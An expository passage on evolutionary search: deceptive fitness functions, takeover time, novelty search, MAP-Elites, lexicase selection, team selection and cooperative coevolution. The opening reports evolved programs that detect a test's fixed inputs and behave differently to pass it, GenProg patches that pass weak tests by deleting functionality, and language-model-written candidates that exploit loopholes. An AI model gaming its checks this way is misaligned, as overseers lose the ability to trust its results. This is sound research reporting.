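Charles Ofria was studying self-copying programs and wanted to stop their copying rate from rising, so that other effects would be easier to see. His system tested each mutant separately and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. The rate rose anyway, because the programs had evolved to detect the test's fixed inputs and stop copying. Ofria then varied the inputs, but programs evolved that only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their copying, so some of them passed the test by chance. He finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates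 along each line of descent and deleting any program that outpaced its ancestors. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that exploits are also common when language models write the candidate programs, even after a check for known loopholes.

According to its published results, GenProg fixed 55 of 105 defects in large programs. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) checked the patches in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* and found correct ones for only 2 of the 105 defects. Some of the tests had checked only that a program finished without reporting an error, whatever its output. For 37 of the 55 defects, no patch gave the right output even on the test inputs. Of the 110 patches that gave the right output on those inputs, 104 were equivalent to a single edit that deleted functionality. Weimer had described similar exploits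 in 2013, but other researchers had still cited the 55 repairs as genuine.

GenProg's developers defend some deletions. *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair* (Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes a patch that closed a security hole in a web server by disabling one kind of text replacement. When they replayed 12,000 past requests that used the affected software, the patch made no statistically detectable difference to the responses. A site under attack might well accept losing that function. But Qi and colleagues had tests that exposed defects in all the patches they judged incorrect, and some patches removed useful features or opened new security holes.

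Qi and colleagues also repeated the runs that had produced incorrect patches, using corrected and stronger tests, and GenProg found no patches at all. They suggest that GenProg may have been unable to make the changes a correct repair needed, or that its search was too inefficient to find them. Most of the faulty programs failed only one test to begin with, so a candidate close to a correct repair often scored no higher than the original program, and the stronger tests gave the search no further guidance.

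## A maze whose dead ends score well: premature convergence

Programs that didn't work could pass all of GenProg's tests. A search can also fail when only the right behaviour earns the top score, if scores have to fall before they can reach it. Lehman and Stanley (2011) built a maze with this property in *Abandoning Objectives*.

They evolved neural networks to steer a simulated robot from a fixed starting point to a goal within a time limit. Six rangefinders measured the distance to the nearest obstacle in different directions. Four more sensors worked as a compass, each switching on when the goal lay in its sector of the robot's surroundings. The network had two outputs, one for turning and one for driving. The score was

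f = b − d

where d is the straight-line distance from the robot's final position to the goal, and b is a constant that keeps every score positive.

This score reflects what the designers wanted, since a robot gets the maximum only by ending at the goal, but it measures distance straight through the walls. If b is 300 and a dead end stops 40 units short of the goal, a robot that drives into the dead end scores 260. The open route first leads away from the goal, to a corner 180 units from it, so a robot that has evolved to follow only the first half of that route scores 120.

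A small change to the dead-end robot's network might make it stop earlier or hit another part of the same wall, and either would lower its score, so the dead end is a local optimum. Meanwhile, selection removes the robots that have started along the right route.

Lehman and Stanley drew two maps. On the medium map, a robot had to weave through a difficult passage to score higher than it would at the best dead end. On the hard map, it had to cross areas that scored much lower than the dead ends before it could reach the goal.

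### How one type takes over

A population can lose its variety surprisingly fast. Suppose the dead-end robots are the best type so far and make up a share p of the population. In a binary tournament, which compares two robots, some other type becomes a parent only if neither is a dead-end robot. That has probability (1 − p)². On average, the best type's share in the next generation is therefore

p′ = 1 − (1 − p)²

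The share starts at 1 per cent and roughly doubles in each of the first few generations. It reaches 15 per cent after four generations, 47 after six and 92 after eight, and passes 99 per cent in the ninth. This assumes that offspring are exact copies and that nothing better appears.

Goldberg and Deb call the time this takes the takeover time. It runs from a single copy of the best agent to the point where all but one of the n agents are copies of it. For tournaments between s agents, it is approximately

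t = [ln n + ln(ln n)] / ln s

With 100 agents and tournaments of two, the formula gives 8.8 generations. Tournaments of four halve that. A population of 10,000 needs only 16.5 generations, so a hundredfold increase in size adds fewer than eight. Lehman and Stanley used populations of 250, which binary tournaments would fill in about ten generations. Each of their runs allowed 250,000 trials, enough for a thousand generations.

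Proportional selection can be far slower. If the scores of 100 agents are spread evenly between 0 and 1, Goldberg and Deb estimate that it takes about 460 generations. That keeps variety for longer, but good new agents also spread more slowly.

These formulas leave out luck, which can eliminate even the best robot before it has any offspring. They also leave out mutation and recombination. Goldberg and Deb warn that a real search won't find the best possible solution in the takeover time, and they treat that time as a rough guide to how long a run can last before mutation becomes the main source of anything new.

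Variety can disappear even when no agent is better than any other. *Analysis of selection noise in genetic algorithms* (Gulayeva, Borrego-Díaz and Sancho-Caparrini, 2025) studies populations in which every agent has the same score. Some agents have several offspring by chance and others have none, and without mutation a lost genome never comes back. If the program draws each parent at random from n agents, two offspring have the same parent with probability 1/n. The chance that two agents differ is therefore multiplied by 1 − 1/n each generation. In a population of 100 it halves every 69 generations, and in a population of 20 every 13 or 14.

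Stochastic universal sampling prevents this kind of loss. It spins the roulette wheel once, with n evenly spaced markers around it, so n equally fit agents each get exactly one offspring.

### Deception in a varied population

Gulayeva and colleagues' populations lost their variety under a flat score, which can't deceive because it doesn't favour any direction. In Lehman and Stanley's maze, the distance score was deceptive, but the population had protection against takeover. Their algorithm, NEAT, starts with small networks and gradually adds neurons and connections. It groups similar networks into species and reduces competition between the groups, so that a new kind of network has time to improve. Even so, only 3 of 40 runs with the distance score solved the hard map, and the robots' final positions clustered around the dead ends.

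Robots controlled by different networks can drive into the same dead end. *Quality Diversity* (2016) calls this genetic aliasing, so variety among genomes doesn't guarantee variety in behaviour. Even a population spread over several dead ends may contain no robot that has started along the open route.

In *A suite of diagnostic metrics for characterizing selection schemes*, Hernandez, Lalejini and Ofria (2022) test separately for the ability to explore several paths at once and the ability to cross a valley of low scores to reach a higher peak. Keeping a population varied helps it explore several paths but may not help it cross a valley.

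Lehman and Stanley define deception more loosely, as any case where a reasonable algorithm fails to reach the goal in a reasonable time. Deception in this sense can't explain the failure, because it means only that the algorithm failed. The hard map also meets the stricter definition, though, since every route to the goal passes through lower scores than those at the dead ends.

In practice, deception and takeover often occur together. A deceptive fitness function gives the highest scores to robots that end up in dead ends, and their offspring then replace the rest of the population. Teams of agents can settle on a safe but poor plan in much the same way.

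### Rewarding new behaviour

Lehman and Stanley then dropped the distance score altogether. In novelty search, a robot scores well by doing something that earlier robots haven't done. The score of robot x is

ρ(x) = [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)] / k

Here μ₁ to μₖ are the k behaviours most similar to x's, taken from the current population and an archive of past behaviours that were unusual when they first appeared. In the maze, a robot's behaviour was its final position, and dist was the squared distance between two final positions.

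Suppose k is 3. A robot that stops in a crowded dead end, with its nearest neighbours 1, 2 and 3 units away, scores (1 + 4 + 9)/3, or about 4.7. A robot that stops in an empty stretch of corridor, with its nearest neighbours 20, 25 and 30 units away, scores about 642. The first robot to enter a dead end also scores well, but later arrivals score less and less, so selection shifts to robots that stop elsewhere. Some of these stop on the open route, and any of their offspring that get further along it also score well.

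Each method used the same NEAT settings and had 40 runs per map. On the hard map, novelty search solved the maze in 39 runs, compared with 3 for the distance score. When Lehman and Stanley gave the robots random scores, 4 runs succeeded. The difference between 3 and 4 is not meaningful with so few runs, but the distance score did no better than random scoring.

On the medium map, the distance score and novelty search both succeeded every time, and random scores succeeded in 21 runs. Novelty search needed 18,274 trials on average, compared with 56,334 for the distance score. The standard deviations were about as large as the averages, but a gap this big is unlikely to be due to chance.

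Lehman and Stanley got a similar result with a two-legged robot that had to walk as far as possible in 15 seconds. A distance score can favour a robot that falls a long way forwards, like Sims's towers, over one that moves its legs in a useful rhythm but falls sooner. For novelty search, they described each robot by its position at every second of the trial. Over 50 runs, robots evolved with novelty search walked 4.04 metres on average, compared with 2.88 for those evolved with the distance score. The best novelty-search robot walked 13.7 metres, about twice as far as the best from the distance score.

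Novelty search does not tend to refine a solution once it has found one. Lehman and Stanley suggest then refining the solution with an ordinary score. They also describe a 2009 replication by Mouret in which novelty alone reached the goal fastest, while combining novelty with distance produced more exact solutions.

### What counts as new

Novelty search does well in a closed maze partly because the robot has few places to go, so a search that keeps spreading out eventually reaches the goal. When Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls from the hard map, robots could drive into the empty space outside, where every slightly different direction counted as new. Novelty search then solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs. The distance score did no better, solving it in 2.

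The number of possible behaviours is only part of the explanation. With the walls back in place, Lehman and Stanley recorded the robot's position 200 times per trial instead of once, which made each behaviour a list of 400 numbers. Novelty search still solved the maze about as quickly. They also reduced the number of possible behaviours by dividing the maze into a grid and treating all robots that stopped in the same square as identical. Even a four-by-four grid worked, although it took 117,107 trials on average, about three times as many as with exact positions.

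Treating different behaviours as identical did more harm when it hid progress. Another test described a robot's behaviour only by its distance from the goal. A robot 40 units away in a dead end therefore counted the same as one 40 units away on the open route, so reaching the second spot earned nothing extra. Only 11 of 40 runs succeeded, though that still beat the distance score, for which the paper reports 4 successes in this passage and 3 elsewhere.

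So the designer of a novelty search still has to decide what matters, but does so by choosing the measure of behaviour instead of the score. *Quality Diversity* calls a measure aligned if finding new behaviours also tends to raise the score. A robot's final position is an aligned measure in a closed maze, because a lineage that keeps reaching new places will eventually reach the goal.

The archive also adds computing time, since the program compares every new robot with past ones. Lehman and Stanley kept this time from growing indefinitely by limiting the archive to 250 entries and overwriting the oldest, and all 40 runs on the hard map succeeded.

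### Sharing scores and splitting the population

Older remedies keep the original score and try to stop one type from taking over. Fitness sharing reduces an agent's score according to how many similar agents there are:

f′(i) = f(i) / [sh(Δ(i,1)) + sh(Δ(i,2)) + … + sh(Δ(i,n))]

Δ(i,j) is the difference between agents i and j. The function sh(Δ) equals 1 − (Δ/σ)^α if Δ is smaller than σ, and 0 otherwise. The designer chooses σ, which sets how different two agents must be before they stop sharing, and α, which sets how quickly sharing decreases as the difference grows.

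The sum includes the agent itself, for which sh is 1. A lone agent therefore keeps its full score, while ten identical agents that score 10 each are reduced to 1 each. Under proportional selection, an unusual agent that scores 2 is now twice as likely to become a parent as any one of the ten.

In *Evolving Neural Networks Reveal Emergent Collective Behavior from Minimal Agent Interactions*, Giardini, Hardy and da Cunha (2024) used fitness sharing to evolve groups of 100 to 200 agents rewarded for staying close to their neighbours. They added sharing because such a population can get stuck with near-identical networks that hardly respond to their inputs. They set α to 1 and σ to 0.38 times the average difference between networks, as a compromise between fast training and avoiding local optima. The groups formed flocks, lanes and other patterns.

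During training, the average shared score rose, then levelled off as the agents became more alike. Sharing then gave unusual agents an advantage, until that advantage balanced the pressure towards uniformity.

For 200 agents, the program has to compare 19,900 pairs. The choice of what to compare matters more. Giardini and colleagues compared the networks' weights, but two networks with different weights can behave the same way. NEAT's species had the same weakness. NEAT already includes a form of fitness sharing, but still failed on the hard map when it used the distance score.

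Island models divide the population into groups that evolve separately and occasionally exchange agents. They are common in evolutionary searches, including some in which a language model writes the candidates. According to *TIDE* (2026), tighter connections between islands spread good traits faster but leave less variety within each island.

*Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) describes a plan to evolve attacks on a reputation system. The plan uses four islands of 50 candidates, arranged in a ring, and copies the two best from each island to the next every ten generations. With binary tournaments, a single best type would take over an undivided population of 200 in about ten generations. On the islands, it would need three migrations to reach the last island and about seven more generations to fill it, or about 37 generations in all. The islands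 delay the takeover but don't prevent it, which leaves more time for a better type to appear.

Migration can also bring an immediate improvement. In *Island-Based Evolutionary Computation with Diverse Surrogates and Adaptive Knowledge Transfer* (2025), islands exchanged candidates every 90 generations, and the error dropped sharply each time. *Hybrid multi-objective evolutionary algorithms for service placement in the computing continuum* (2026) found that migration made the islands slightly more alike but seemed to stop single lineages from dominating.

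Islands are less useful against deception, because they all use the same score. If every island has filled up with dead-end robots, exchanging robots between islands achieves little. Goldberg and Deb argue that islands can evolve different good parts for later crosses to combine, but that some genome formats make those parts hard to cut out and join.

The reputation plan also includes fitness sharing, five restarts from different random seeds and a second, different kind of search method. Restarts are a good way to detect premature convergence, but they do little to overcome deception. The distance score solved the hard map in 3 of 40 runs. At that rate, five runs would have about a one-in-three chance of solving it at least once, and matching the success rate of a single novelty search run would take nearly 50.

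### Archives of different good solutions

MAP-Elites still uses the score, but only to compare agents that behave alike. The designer divides the possible behaviours into cells, such as squares of the maze, and the program stores the best agent found for each cell. It then makes altered copies of stored agents and puts each copy in the cell that matches its behaviour if that cell is empty or holds a lower-scoring agent. A robot halfway along the open route never competes with one in a dead end, so it can stay in its cell and produce offspring that get further.

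Methods like this are called quality-diversity algorithms because they look for the best agent of each kind, not just the best overall. On some problems they have a provable advantage. In *Quality-Diversity Algorithms Can Provably Be Helpful for Optimization*, Qian, Xue and Wang (2024) compared MAP-Elites with a standard evolutionary algorithm that only seeks higher scores. One problem they studied was set cover, where the goal is to find the collection of sets with the lowest total weight that together contain every item. MAP-Elites finds solutions with essentially the best guarantee possible for any fast algorithm, in time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size. On some instances, the other algorithm needs exponential time on average. The proof doesn't establish how common those instances are.

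The evidence from mazes is mixed. *Overcoming Deceptiveness in Fitness Optimization with Unsupervised Quality-Diversity* (Coiffard, Templier and Cully, 2025) compares methods in a simulated maze, giving each one 20 runs of a million trials. An ordinary genetic algorithm got stuck, while MAP-Elites reached the goal.

MAP-Elites' performance depended heavily on the behaviour measure. It needed about 200,000 trials with final position and about 900,000 with average readings from the robot's laser range sensors, and it didn't work with the proportion of bumper contacts.

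AURORA, a related method, avoids the choice by training a neural network to build a behaviour measure from recorded sensor data. It also solved the maze, but it took 1.5 times as many trials as MAP-Elites using final position, and training the network required extra computation. AURORA did better when the program periodically deleted a random 95 per cent of its archive, sparing the best agent. Coiffard and colleagues suggest that early archives fill up with similar robots stuck in the same places, and that these robots distort the learned measure.

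Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Novelty Search with Cross-Task Collaborative Discovery*, got much worse results from MAP-Elites. On six deceptive maze tasks with ten runs each, it found a way to the goal in only 7 of the 60 runs, while ordinary novelty search succeeded in 30. The mazes and settings differed from those of Coiffard and colleagues, so both results may be right, but MAP-Elites can't be relied on to overcome deception.

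Liu and colleagues' own method succeeded in 59 of the 60 runs. It ran novelty searches in two related mazes at once, pushed them towards different parts of genome space, and let each reuse agents the other had found. How often they exchanged agents depended on how useful earlier exchanges had been. The method is promising, but it requires a second, related task.

### Lexicase selection

Novelty search and MAP-Elites need a measure of behaviour, whereas lexicase selection needs several scores for each agent, such as its results on separate test cases. To pick each parent, the program puts the cases in a new random order and keeps only the agents that did best on the first one. It then keeps the best of those on the second case, and continues until one agent is left or the cases run out.

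Suppose three agents score (10, 0, 0), (0, 10, 0) and (6, 6, 6) on three cases. The third agent has the highest total, so it would win every tournament it entered. Under lexicase selection, the case that comes first decides the outcome, so each agent has a one-in-three chance of being selected, and both specialists have a good chance of leaving offspring. However, the method can miss a good all-rounder. Without the third case, the third agent would still have the highest total but could never become a parent.

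*Objectives Are All You Need* (Boldi, Ding and Spector, 2023) applied lexicase selection to a deceptive maze by dividing the maze into regions and scoring the robot's progress in each separately. A robot could then become a parent because it did well in one region, even if it had moved away from the goal in another. This version found the best solution sooner than MAP-Elites.

The knight's tour is a puzzle in which a chess knight must visit every square of the board exactly once. The number of squares visited is a deceptive score because a tour that misses one square may look nothing like a complete tour. Lexicase selection also beat MAP-Elites on this puzzle once Boldi and colleagues had split the board into 16 or 64 parts. On a maze task without deception, MAP-Elites explored more widely.

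Hernandez, Lalejini and Ofria (2021), in *An Exploration of Exploration*, confirmed that lexicase selection explores better than tournament selection, but found that how well it explores can depend on the population size relative to the number of test cases. They also found that adding test cases that reward novelty could make it explore less well.

A simpler change to tournament selection may sometimes work as well. In *Was Tournament Selection All We Ever Needed?*, Geiger, Briesch and colleagues (2025) evolved formulas to fit data. Ordinary tournament selection kept the least variety of the methods they tried. When they scored each generation on only a tenth of the training data, variety under tournament selection rose almost to the level of ordinary lexicase selection. The formulas were about as accurate as those from lexicase selection, and tournament selection ran much faster.

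A likely reason is that the best agent on one sample may not be the best on the next, so no type gets nine favourable generations in a row. But Lehman and Stanley's distance score can't be sampled, because each robot gets a single number at the end of its trial.

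## Foraging robots: scoring the individual or the team

Each maze robot ran alone, so its score depended only on its own driving. When robots work as a team, the designer must also decide whether team-mates share a genome and whether the computer scores and breeds individual robots or whole teams, a choice called the level of selection. Waibel, Keller and Floreano (2009), in *Genetic Team Composition and Level of Selection in the Evolution of Cooperation*, tried every combination of the two. Most earlier researchers had used genetically identical team-mates and selected whole teams, but they rarely discussed why they chose that level of selection.

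### Two kinds of team, two levels of selection

The experiment simulated ten two-wheeled robots, modelled on a real robot about the size of a sugar cube. They had three minutes to push tokens into a strip along the one white wall of an arena 50 cm square. One robot could move a small token, but moving a large one took at least two.

Each population had 100 teams. In an identical team, all ten robots carried copies of one genome. In a mixed team, each robot had its own genome, which was no more similar to its team-mates' genomes than to those of robots in other teams.

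Under individual selection, the computer picked parents from all the robots in the population, according to their own scores. Under team selection, it picked parent teams by their members' total score. If the teams were mixed, it then took a random member of each chosen team as the parent. Both methods used roulette-wheel selection.

Waibel and colleagues tested the four combinations on three tasks, with 20 runs of 300 generations for each combination and task.

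| Task | Tokens in the arena | Points for each token |
|---|---|---|
| Individual foraging | 6 small | 1 to the robot that delivers it |
| Cooperative foraging | 4 large | 1 to each of the ten robots |
| Altruistic foraging | 6 small and 4 large | As above for each kind |

The level of selection mattered only in mixed teams. In teams of identical robots it made no significant difference in any task, because a team's slice of the roulette wheel is the sum of its members' slices, and all of those belong to the same genome.

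### When no robot needs help

With only small tokens in the arena, mixed teams under individual selection did best and collected nearly everything in most trials. They had the advantage of greater genetic variety, because 100 mixed teams contain 1,000 different genomes and 100 identical teams contain only 100. But each genome in an identical team was tested ten times as often, since ten robots carried it.

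To correct this imbalance, Waibel and colleagues cut the number of trials for identical teams from ten to one and reduced the mixed population to 100 robots. Both methods then tested 100 genomes ten times each, and the difference in performance disappeared. The mixed teams had apparently done better because they tried more genomes.

Mixed teams under team selection came last, with or without this correction. A mixed team's score depends on all its members, so it can be a poor guide to the quality of any one genome. Suppose that, in teams of ten, an ordinary robot scores 1 and one exceptional robot scores 2. Individual selection gives the exceptional robot about twice as many offspring as an ordinary one. Under team selection, its team scores 11 and an ordinary team scores 10, so the exceptional robot and its nine ordinary team-mates each get only 10 per cent more offspring than average. Repeating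 the trial doesn't help much, because the same ten robots stay together. In an identical team, all ten robots would be exceptional, and the team would score 20.

### When every token needs two robots

Identical teams did best with large tokens, and their best scores were up to 70 per cent higher than those of mixed teams. Mixed teams did about equally badly under both levels of selection. Every member of a team got the same points from a large token, so individual scores did not show which robots had pushed it. This is a credit assignment problem, in which it is hard to work out how much each agent contributed to a joint result.

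Correcting for the number of genomes did not eliminate the gap this time. Waibel and colleagues then also split the ten points for each large token between the two robots that had pushed it, five each. With this change, mixed teams under individual selection did better than mixed teams under team selection, but still worse than identical teams.

Waibel and colleagues suggest that the remaining gap arises because the search is harder for mixed teams. A robot in a mixed team has to coordinate with nine kinds of partner, rather than the one kind in an identical team, and its offspring will meet a different nine. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it separately.

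The correction also relied on the simulator's record of which robots had pushed each token. Designers often lack that information. A later case, on rovers, covers scores meant to isolate one agent's contribution.

### One small token and one large token

When the arena held both kinds of token, the identical teams again did best, collecting a larger share of the large tokens than of the small ones. Mixed teams under individual selection took most of the small tokens and very few of the large ones. The large tokens were worth 40 of the 46 points available to the team, so a team that collected only small ones could get at most 13 per cent of the total.

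The points for a single token show why a robot might neglect the large ones. The population averages below are for 1,000 robots.

| | Small token | Large token |
|---|---|---|
| Points to a robot that pushes it | 1 | 1 |
| Points to a team-mate that does nothing | 0 | 1 |
| Rise in the population's average score | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Pusher's gain over that team-mate | 1 | 0 |
| Pusher's gain over the population average | 0.999 | 0.99 |

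Waibel and colleagues emphasise that a small token puts its pusher ahead of its team-mates and a large token doesn't. That can't be the whole explanation, because the computer picked parents from the whole population, and by that comparison the two tokens were worth almost the same to the robot that pushed them. The other part is effort. Floreano and Keller (2010) point out in *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* that a large token earned its pusher no more than a small one but was harder to push.

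Suppose one robot is already waiting at a large token, and a second robot could deliver two small tokens in the time it would take to help. The second robot gets 2 points if it ignores the large token and 1 if it helps, although helping would raise the team's total by 10 points instead of 2. In a mixed team, the other nine robots are a random sample of the population, so the points they gain don't help spread the helper's genome in particular, and robots that ignore large tokens have more offspring.

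Waibel and colleagues showed that sharing the reward across the team can quickly undo cooperation under individual selection. They first evolved mixed teams with five points for each of the two robots that pushed a large token, and by generation 300 these teams favoured large tokens. They then returned to giving every team member one point for each large token. By generation 500 the teams favoured small tokens, and their total score had fallen significantly. Some robots still pushed large tokens, probably because their simple networks could not reliably tell the two kinds apart.

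A large token was worth ten points to the team before and after the change, so the team's total still measured what the designers wanted. Cooperation collapsed because selection acted on each robot's share of that total. The average robot scored lower than before, much as everyone ends up worse off when Hawks spread through a population of Doves.

Team selection avoided this problem even in mixed teams, which collected a larger share of the large tokens than of the small ones. But it was so inefficient that these teams' total score did not differ significantly from that of mixed teams under individual selection.

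### Relatedness and Hamilton's rule

The biologist W. D. Hamilton explained in 1964 how a behaviour that costs an animal offspring can still spread. According to Hamilton's rule, it spreads if

rb > c

Here c is the fitness the helper loses and b is the total fitness gained by those it helps. Relatedness, r, measures how much more genetically alike the helper and those it helps are than random members of the population. In the example, the helper loses 1 point and its team-mates gain 9 in total, so selection favours helping if r is greater than 1/9. Helping dies out in a mixed team, where r is 0, but spreads in an identical team, where r is 1, because the points a robot gives away go to copies of its own genome.

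*A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism* (Waibel, Floreano and Keller, 2011) tested the rule directly by evolving groups of eight simulated robots that collected food items. A third output of each robot's network decided whether the robot kept the reward for an item or gave it up so that the other seven could share a separate reward. The researchers could set c and b exactly by changing the sizes of the two rewards.

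The experimenters set r, the probability that two random members of a group share a genome, by varying the number of clones in the group. For example, if six of the eight robots are clones and the other two have their own genomes, r is (6 × 5)/(8 × 7), or about 0.54.

Waibel and colleagues combined five levels of relatedness (r) with five cost-to-benefit ratios (c/b) and ran each combination 20 times. Sharing became common whenever r was greater than c/b and rare whenever r was smaller. Unrelated robots shared almost nothing even when the cost was a hundredth of the benefit. When r equalled c/b, the robots shared about half their items on average, but the amount varied widely between runs, as expected if selection favours neither behaviour.

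This is good evidence for Hamilton's rule in a system where each act of sharing has a fixed cost and benefit. With large tokens, the benefit of helping depends on how many others help, because a robot that pushes one alone achieves nothing. The rule explains why identical teams pushed large tokens and mixed teams under individual selection didn't, but an exact threshold would be hard to calculate. *The inclusive fitness controversy* (2017) also notes that the rule's most general form is so abstract that what it explains is open to debate.

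*Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* (2016) found a similar effect in pairs of simulated robots. Those paired with clones evolved to help often, while those paired with random partners helped less than expected by chance. These robots had no memory of past meetings. Unrelated agents that do remember can also cooperate, although cheats may undermine this cooperation (see the later case on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma).

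The method of selection can also affect cooperation. Lichocki, Floreano and Keller (2014) compared five methods in *Selection methods regulate evolution of cooperation in digital evolution* and found that relatedness favoured cooperation under all of them. The size of the benefit affected the average level of cooperation only under proportional methods. Under tournament and truncation selection, a larger benefit has no effect unless it changes the order of the scores. These two methods could also produce populations in which different strategies coexisted.

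For tasks without specialised roles, Waibel and colleagues recommend teams of genetically identical robots when it is hard to judge in advance how much cooperation the task needs. They warn that fewer genomes are tested with such teams, which may lead to premature convergence, and suggest using many teams to prevent it.

### Predators with different jobs

Rollins and Schrum (2017), in *Balancing Selection Pressures, Multiple Objectives, and Neural Modularity*, studied a task that does reward specialisation, and got the best results from individual scores. Three simulated predators had to catch two prey on a 100-by-100 grid. Opposite edges joined up, so the prey had no corners to get trapped in, and each prey fled from the nearest predator. Predators that simply chased the prey tended to go round in circles. In successful teams, one predator usually blocked a prey's path while the others herded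 it and closed in.

Each of the three predators came from its own population, which made it easier for them to evolve different roles. Each genome also had trials in ten randomly drawn teams, so a good genome was less likely to suffer from one set of bad partners. Rollins and Schrum kept the objectives separate and looked for the best trade-offs, as Trianni and López-Ibáñez recommend. They compared three sets of scores:

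- Individual scores counted a predator's own catches and its final distance from each prey.
- Team scores counted the team's catches and the predators' average distance from each prey.
- Combined scores used all six objectives.

With ordinary networks, individual and combined scores worked almost equally well, and team scores did much worse. These results seem to conflict with the token experiment because the incentives were different. A robot got its point for a large token even if it stayed at the other end of the arena, whereas a predator had to reach the prey to score an individual catch. Rollins and Schrum also note that a blocker could make the catch itself, so helping the team often raised its own score.

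They suspect that the distance part of the team score caused the trouble. Suppose two predators are 2 squares from a prey and a third, the blocker, is waiting 50 squares away. Their average distance is 18. If the blocker leaves its position and moves to within 20 squares, the average falls to 8 and all three predators score better, although the prey now has a way out. With individual scores, the blocker's distance doesn't lower the scores of the two chasers.

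This explanation is incomplete because the blocker itself scores badly on distance either way. Rollins and Schrum add that each predator competes only with its own population. If most members of that population block, none of them loses much by blocking. But they did not try a team score without the distance term, so the result may be due more to this particular score than to team scoring in general.

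Changing the networks removed the problem. Rollins and Schrum gave each predator two sets of outputs and let its network switch between them at every step. The predators used one set mainly to chase and the other to block and herd. With these networks, all three scoring methods produced teams that caught nearly all the prey, and performance levelled off by about generation 150.

### Hens bred by the cage

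Animal breeders also have to choose whether to select individuals or groups. According to *Shifting the Level of Selection in Science* (2023), breeding from the hens that lay the most eggs can reduce the total number of eggs, because the most productive hens in a coop are also the ones that peck and cannibalise the others.

Muir (1996), in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, instead housed hens with the same father together and kept or rejected each family as a group. Yearly mortality fell from 68 per cent in the second generation to 8.8 per cent in the sixth, with most of the improvement in survival coming by the third. Eggs per hen housed rose from 91 to 237 a year. Average survival roughly doubled, from 169 to 348 days, while the rate of laying rose by about a third, so most of the extra eggs came from hens living longer.

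Mortality in the sixth generation was close to the 9.1 per cent in an unselected line whose hens lived alone. This suggests that the selected hens had almost stopped killing each other. But the comparison didn't include unselected hens in shared cages over the same years, so other changes may have contributed to the fall. *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail* (Muir, Bijma and Schinckel, 2013) fills part of this gap, reporting that individual selection from the same original stock made survival worse.

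Muir's hens lived with relatives and the breeders also selected them as groups, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. The quail experiment comes closer to separating them. Muir and colleagues bred two lines for weight at 43 days, with 16 birds to a cage. Cage-mates had the same father in one line and came from different families in the other. In both lines, the researchers chose individual birds for breeding using the same statistical method, which combined the weights of a bird and its relatives. They counted a bird that died before weighing as zero grams.

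Weight rose by 1.30 grams per round of selection in the family cages. In the mixed cages it rose by 0.13 grams, too small to distinguish from no change. Mortality in the later rounds was 6.6 per cent in the family cages and 8.5 per cent in the mixed ones. A family that injures its cage-mates lowers its own recorded weights when relatives live together, whereas in mixed cages the damage appears in other families' records.

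*Interaction of direct and social genetic effects with feeding regime* summarises an earlier quail experiment that shows the danger of ignoring that damage. Selecting birds only for their genes' effects on their own weight did not increase weight and led to more deaths.

Breeding from whole families means that fewer families contribute to the next generation. Inbreeding increases and useful genes can disappear by chance, which is the same loss of variety that limits evolutionary searches. Muir and colleagues therefore prefer to select individuals while giving some weight to the group's performance. They calculate that for quail housed with half-siblings, giving the group's performance a weight of 20 per cent would achieve nearly as much as selecting whole groups.

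## Rovers that must coordinate: teams that settle for a safe but poor plan

Rollins and Schrum evolved each of their three predators in a separate population, a method usually called cooperative coevolution. Potter and De Jong's *Cooperative Coevolution* (2000) presents it as a way to evolve the parts of a solution as cooperating species.

Panait, Wiegand and Luke (2004) describe Potter's version in *A Sensitivity Analysis of a Cooperative Coevolutionary Algorithm Biased for Optimization*. To score a candidate for one role, the algorithm teams it with a partner from each of the other populations, runs the team, and gives the candidate the team's score. The partners may be random draws or the best candidates of the previous generation. The algorithm usually repeats this with several sets of partners and keeps the average or best score. Each population then selects parents and produces offspring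 separately.

This divides a large search into smaller ones. If a team has three roles and each role has 100 possible controllers, there are a million possible teams, but each population searches only 100 controllers. But a controller's score depends on its partners, which are also evolving.

### The climbing game

*The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) introduced a small game that shows how a team can settle for a safe but poor plan. Two agents each choose action A, B or C without knowing the other's choice, and both receive the same payoff. The last two columns below give the first agent's average payoff when partners choosing A, B and C are equally common, and its payoff with the best partner.

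| First agent | Partner plays A | Partner plays B | Partner plays C | Average | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11 | −30 | 0 | −6.3 | 11 |
| B | −30 | 7 | 6 | −5.7 | 7 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1.7 | 5 |

The best joint plan is for both agents to play A. But for the first agent, A averages −6.3 with random partners, the worst of the three actions, because some partners play B. C never scores below 0, so it has the best average. C also has the best average for the second agent, whose averages for A, B and C are −6.3, −7.7 and 3.7. Scoring each action by its result with its best partner reverses the first agent's ranking, putting A first and C last.

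Suppose selection on the averages has filled both populations with C, for a payoff of 5. A first agent that switches to B now gets 6, so B spreads in the first population. The second agent then does better with B too, which raises the payoff to 7. Improvement stops there, because an agent that switches to A on its own gets −30. Both agents playing B is a Nash equilibrium, as is both playing A, so the team cannot move from one to the other through single-agent switches that each raise the payoff.

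Wiegand named this failure relative overgeneralisation. The search favours candidates that do fairly well with many partners over those that do best with the right one. Wiegand's mathematical model, which Vo and Luke (2009) summarise in *Cooperative Coevolution and Univariate Estimation of Distribution Algorithms*, assumes infinite populations and pairs each candidate with every possible partner. Even then, the search can settle on the poorer plan. An infinite population can't lose a type of candidate by chance, so using a larger population doesn't solve the problem by itself.

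A safe plan is sometimes the right one. Suppose the partner carries out the agreed action with probability p and otherwise picks one of the other two at random. An agent that plays A then gets 26p − 15 on average, and one that plays C gets 5p, so A is better only if the partner is reliable more than about 71 per cent of the time. For a team with unreliable members, the designer may well prefer C. Settling for C is a failure when the partners will be reliable once evolution is over, but A's fitness was measured with the random partners of the first few generations.

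### Favouring good partners

In 2003 Panait, Wiegand and Luke proposed a score that mixes a candidate's actual results with its potential:

f = (1 − δ)g + δg′

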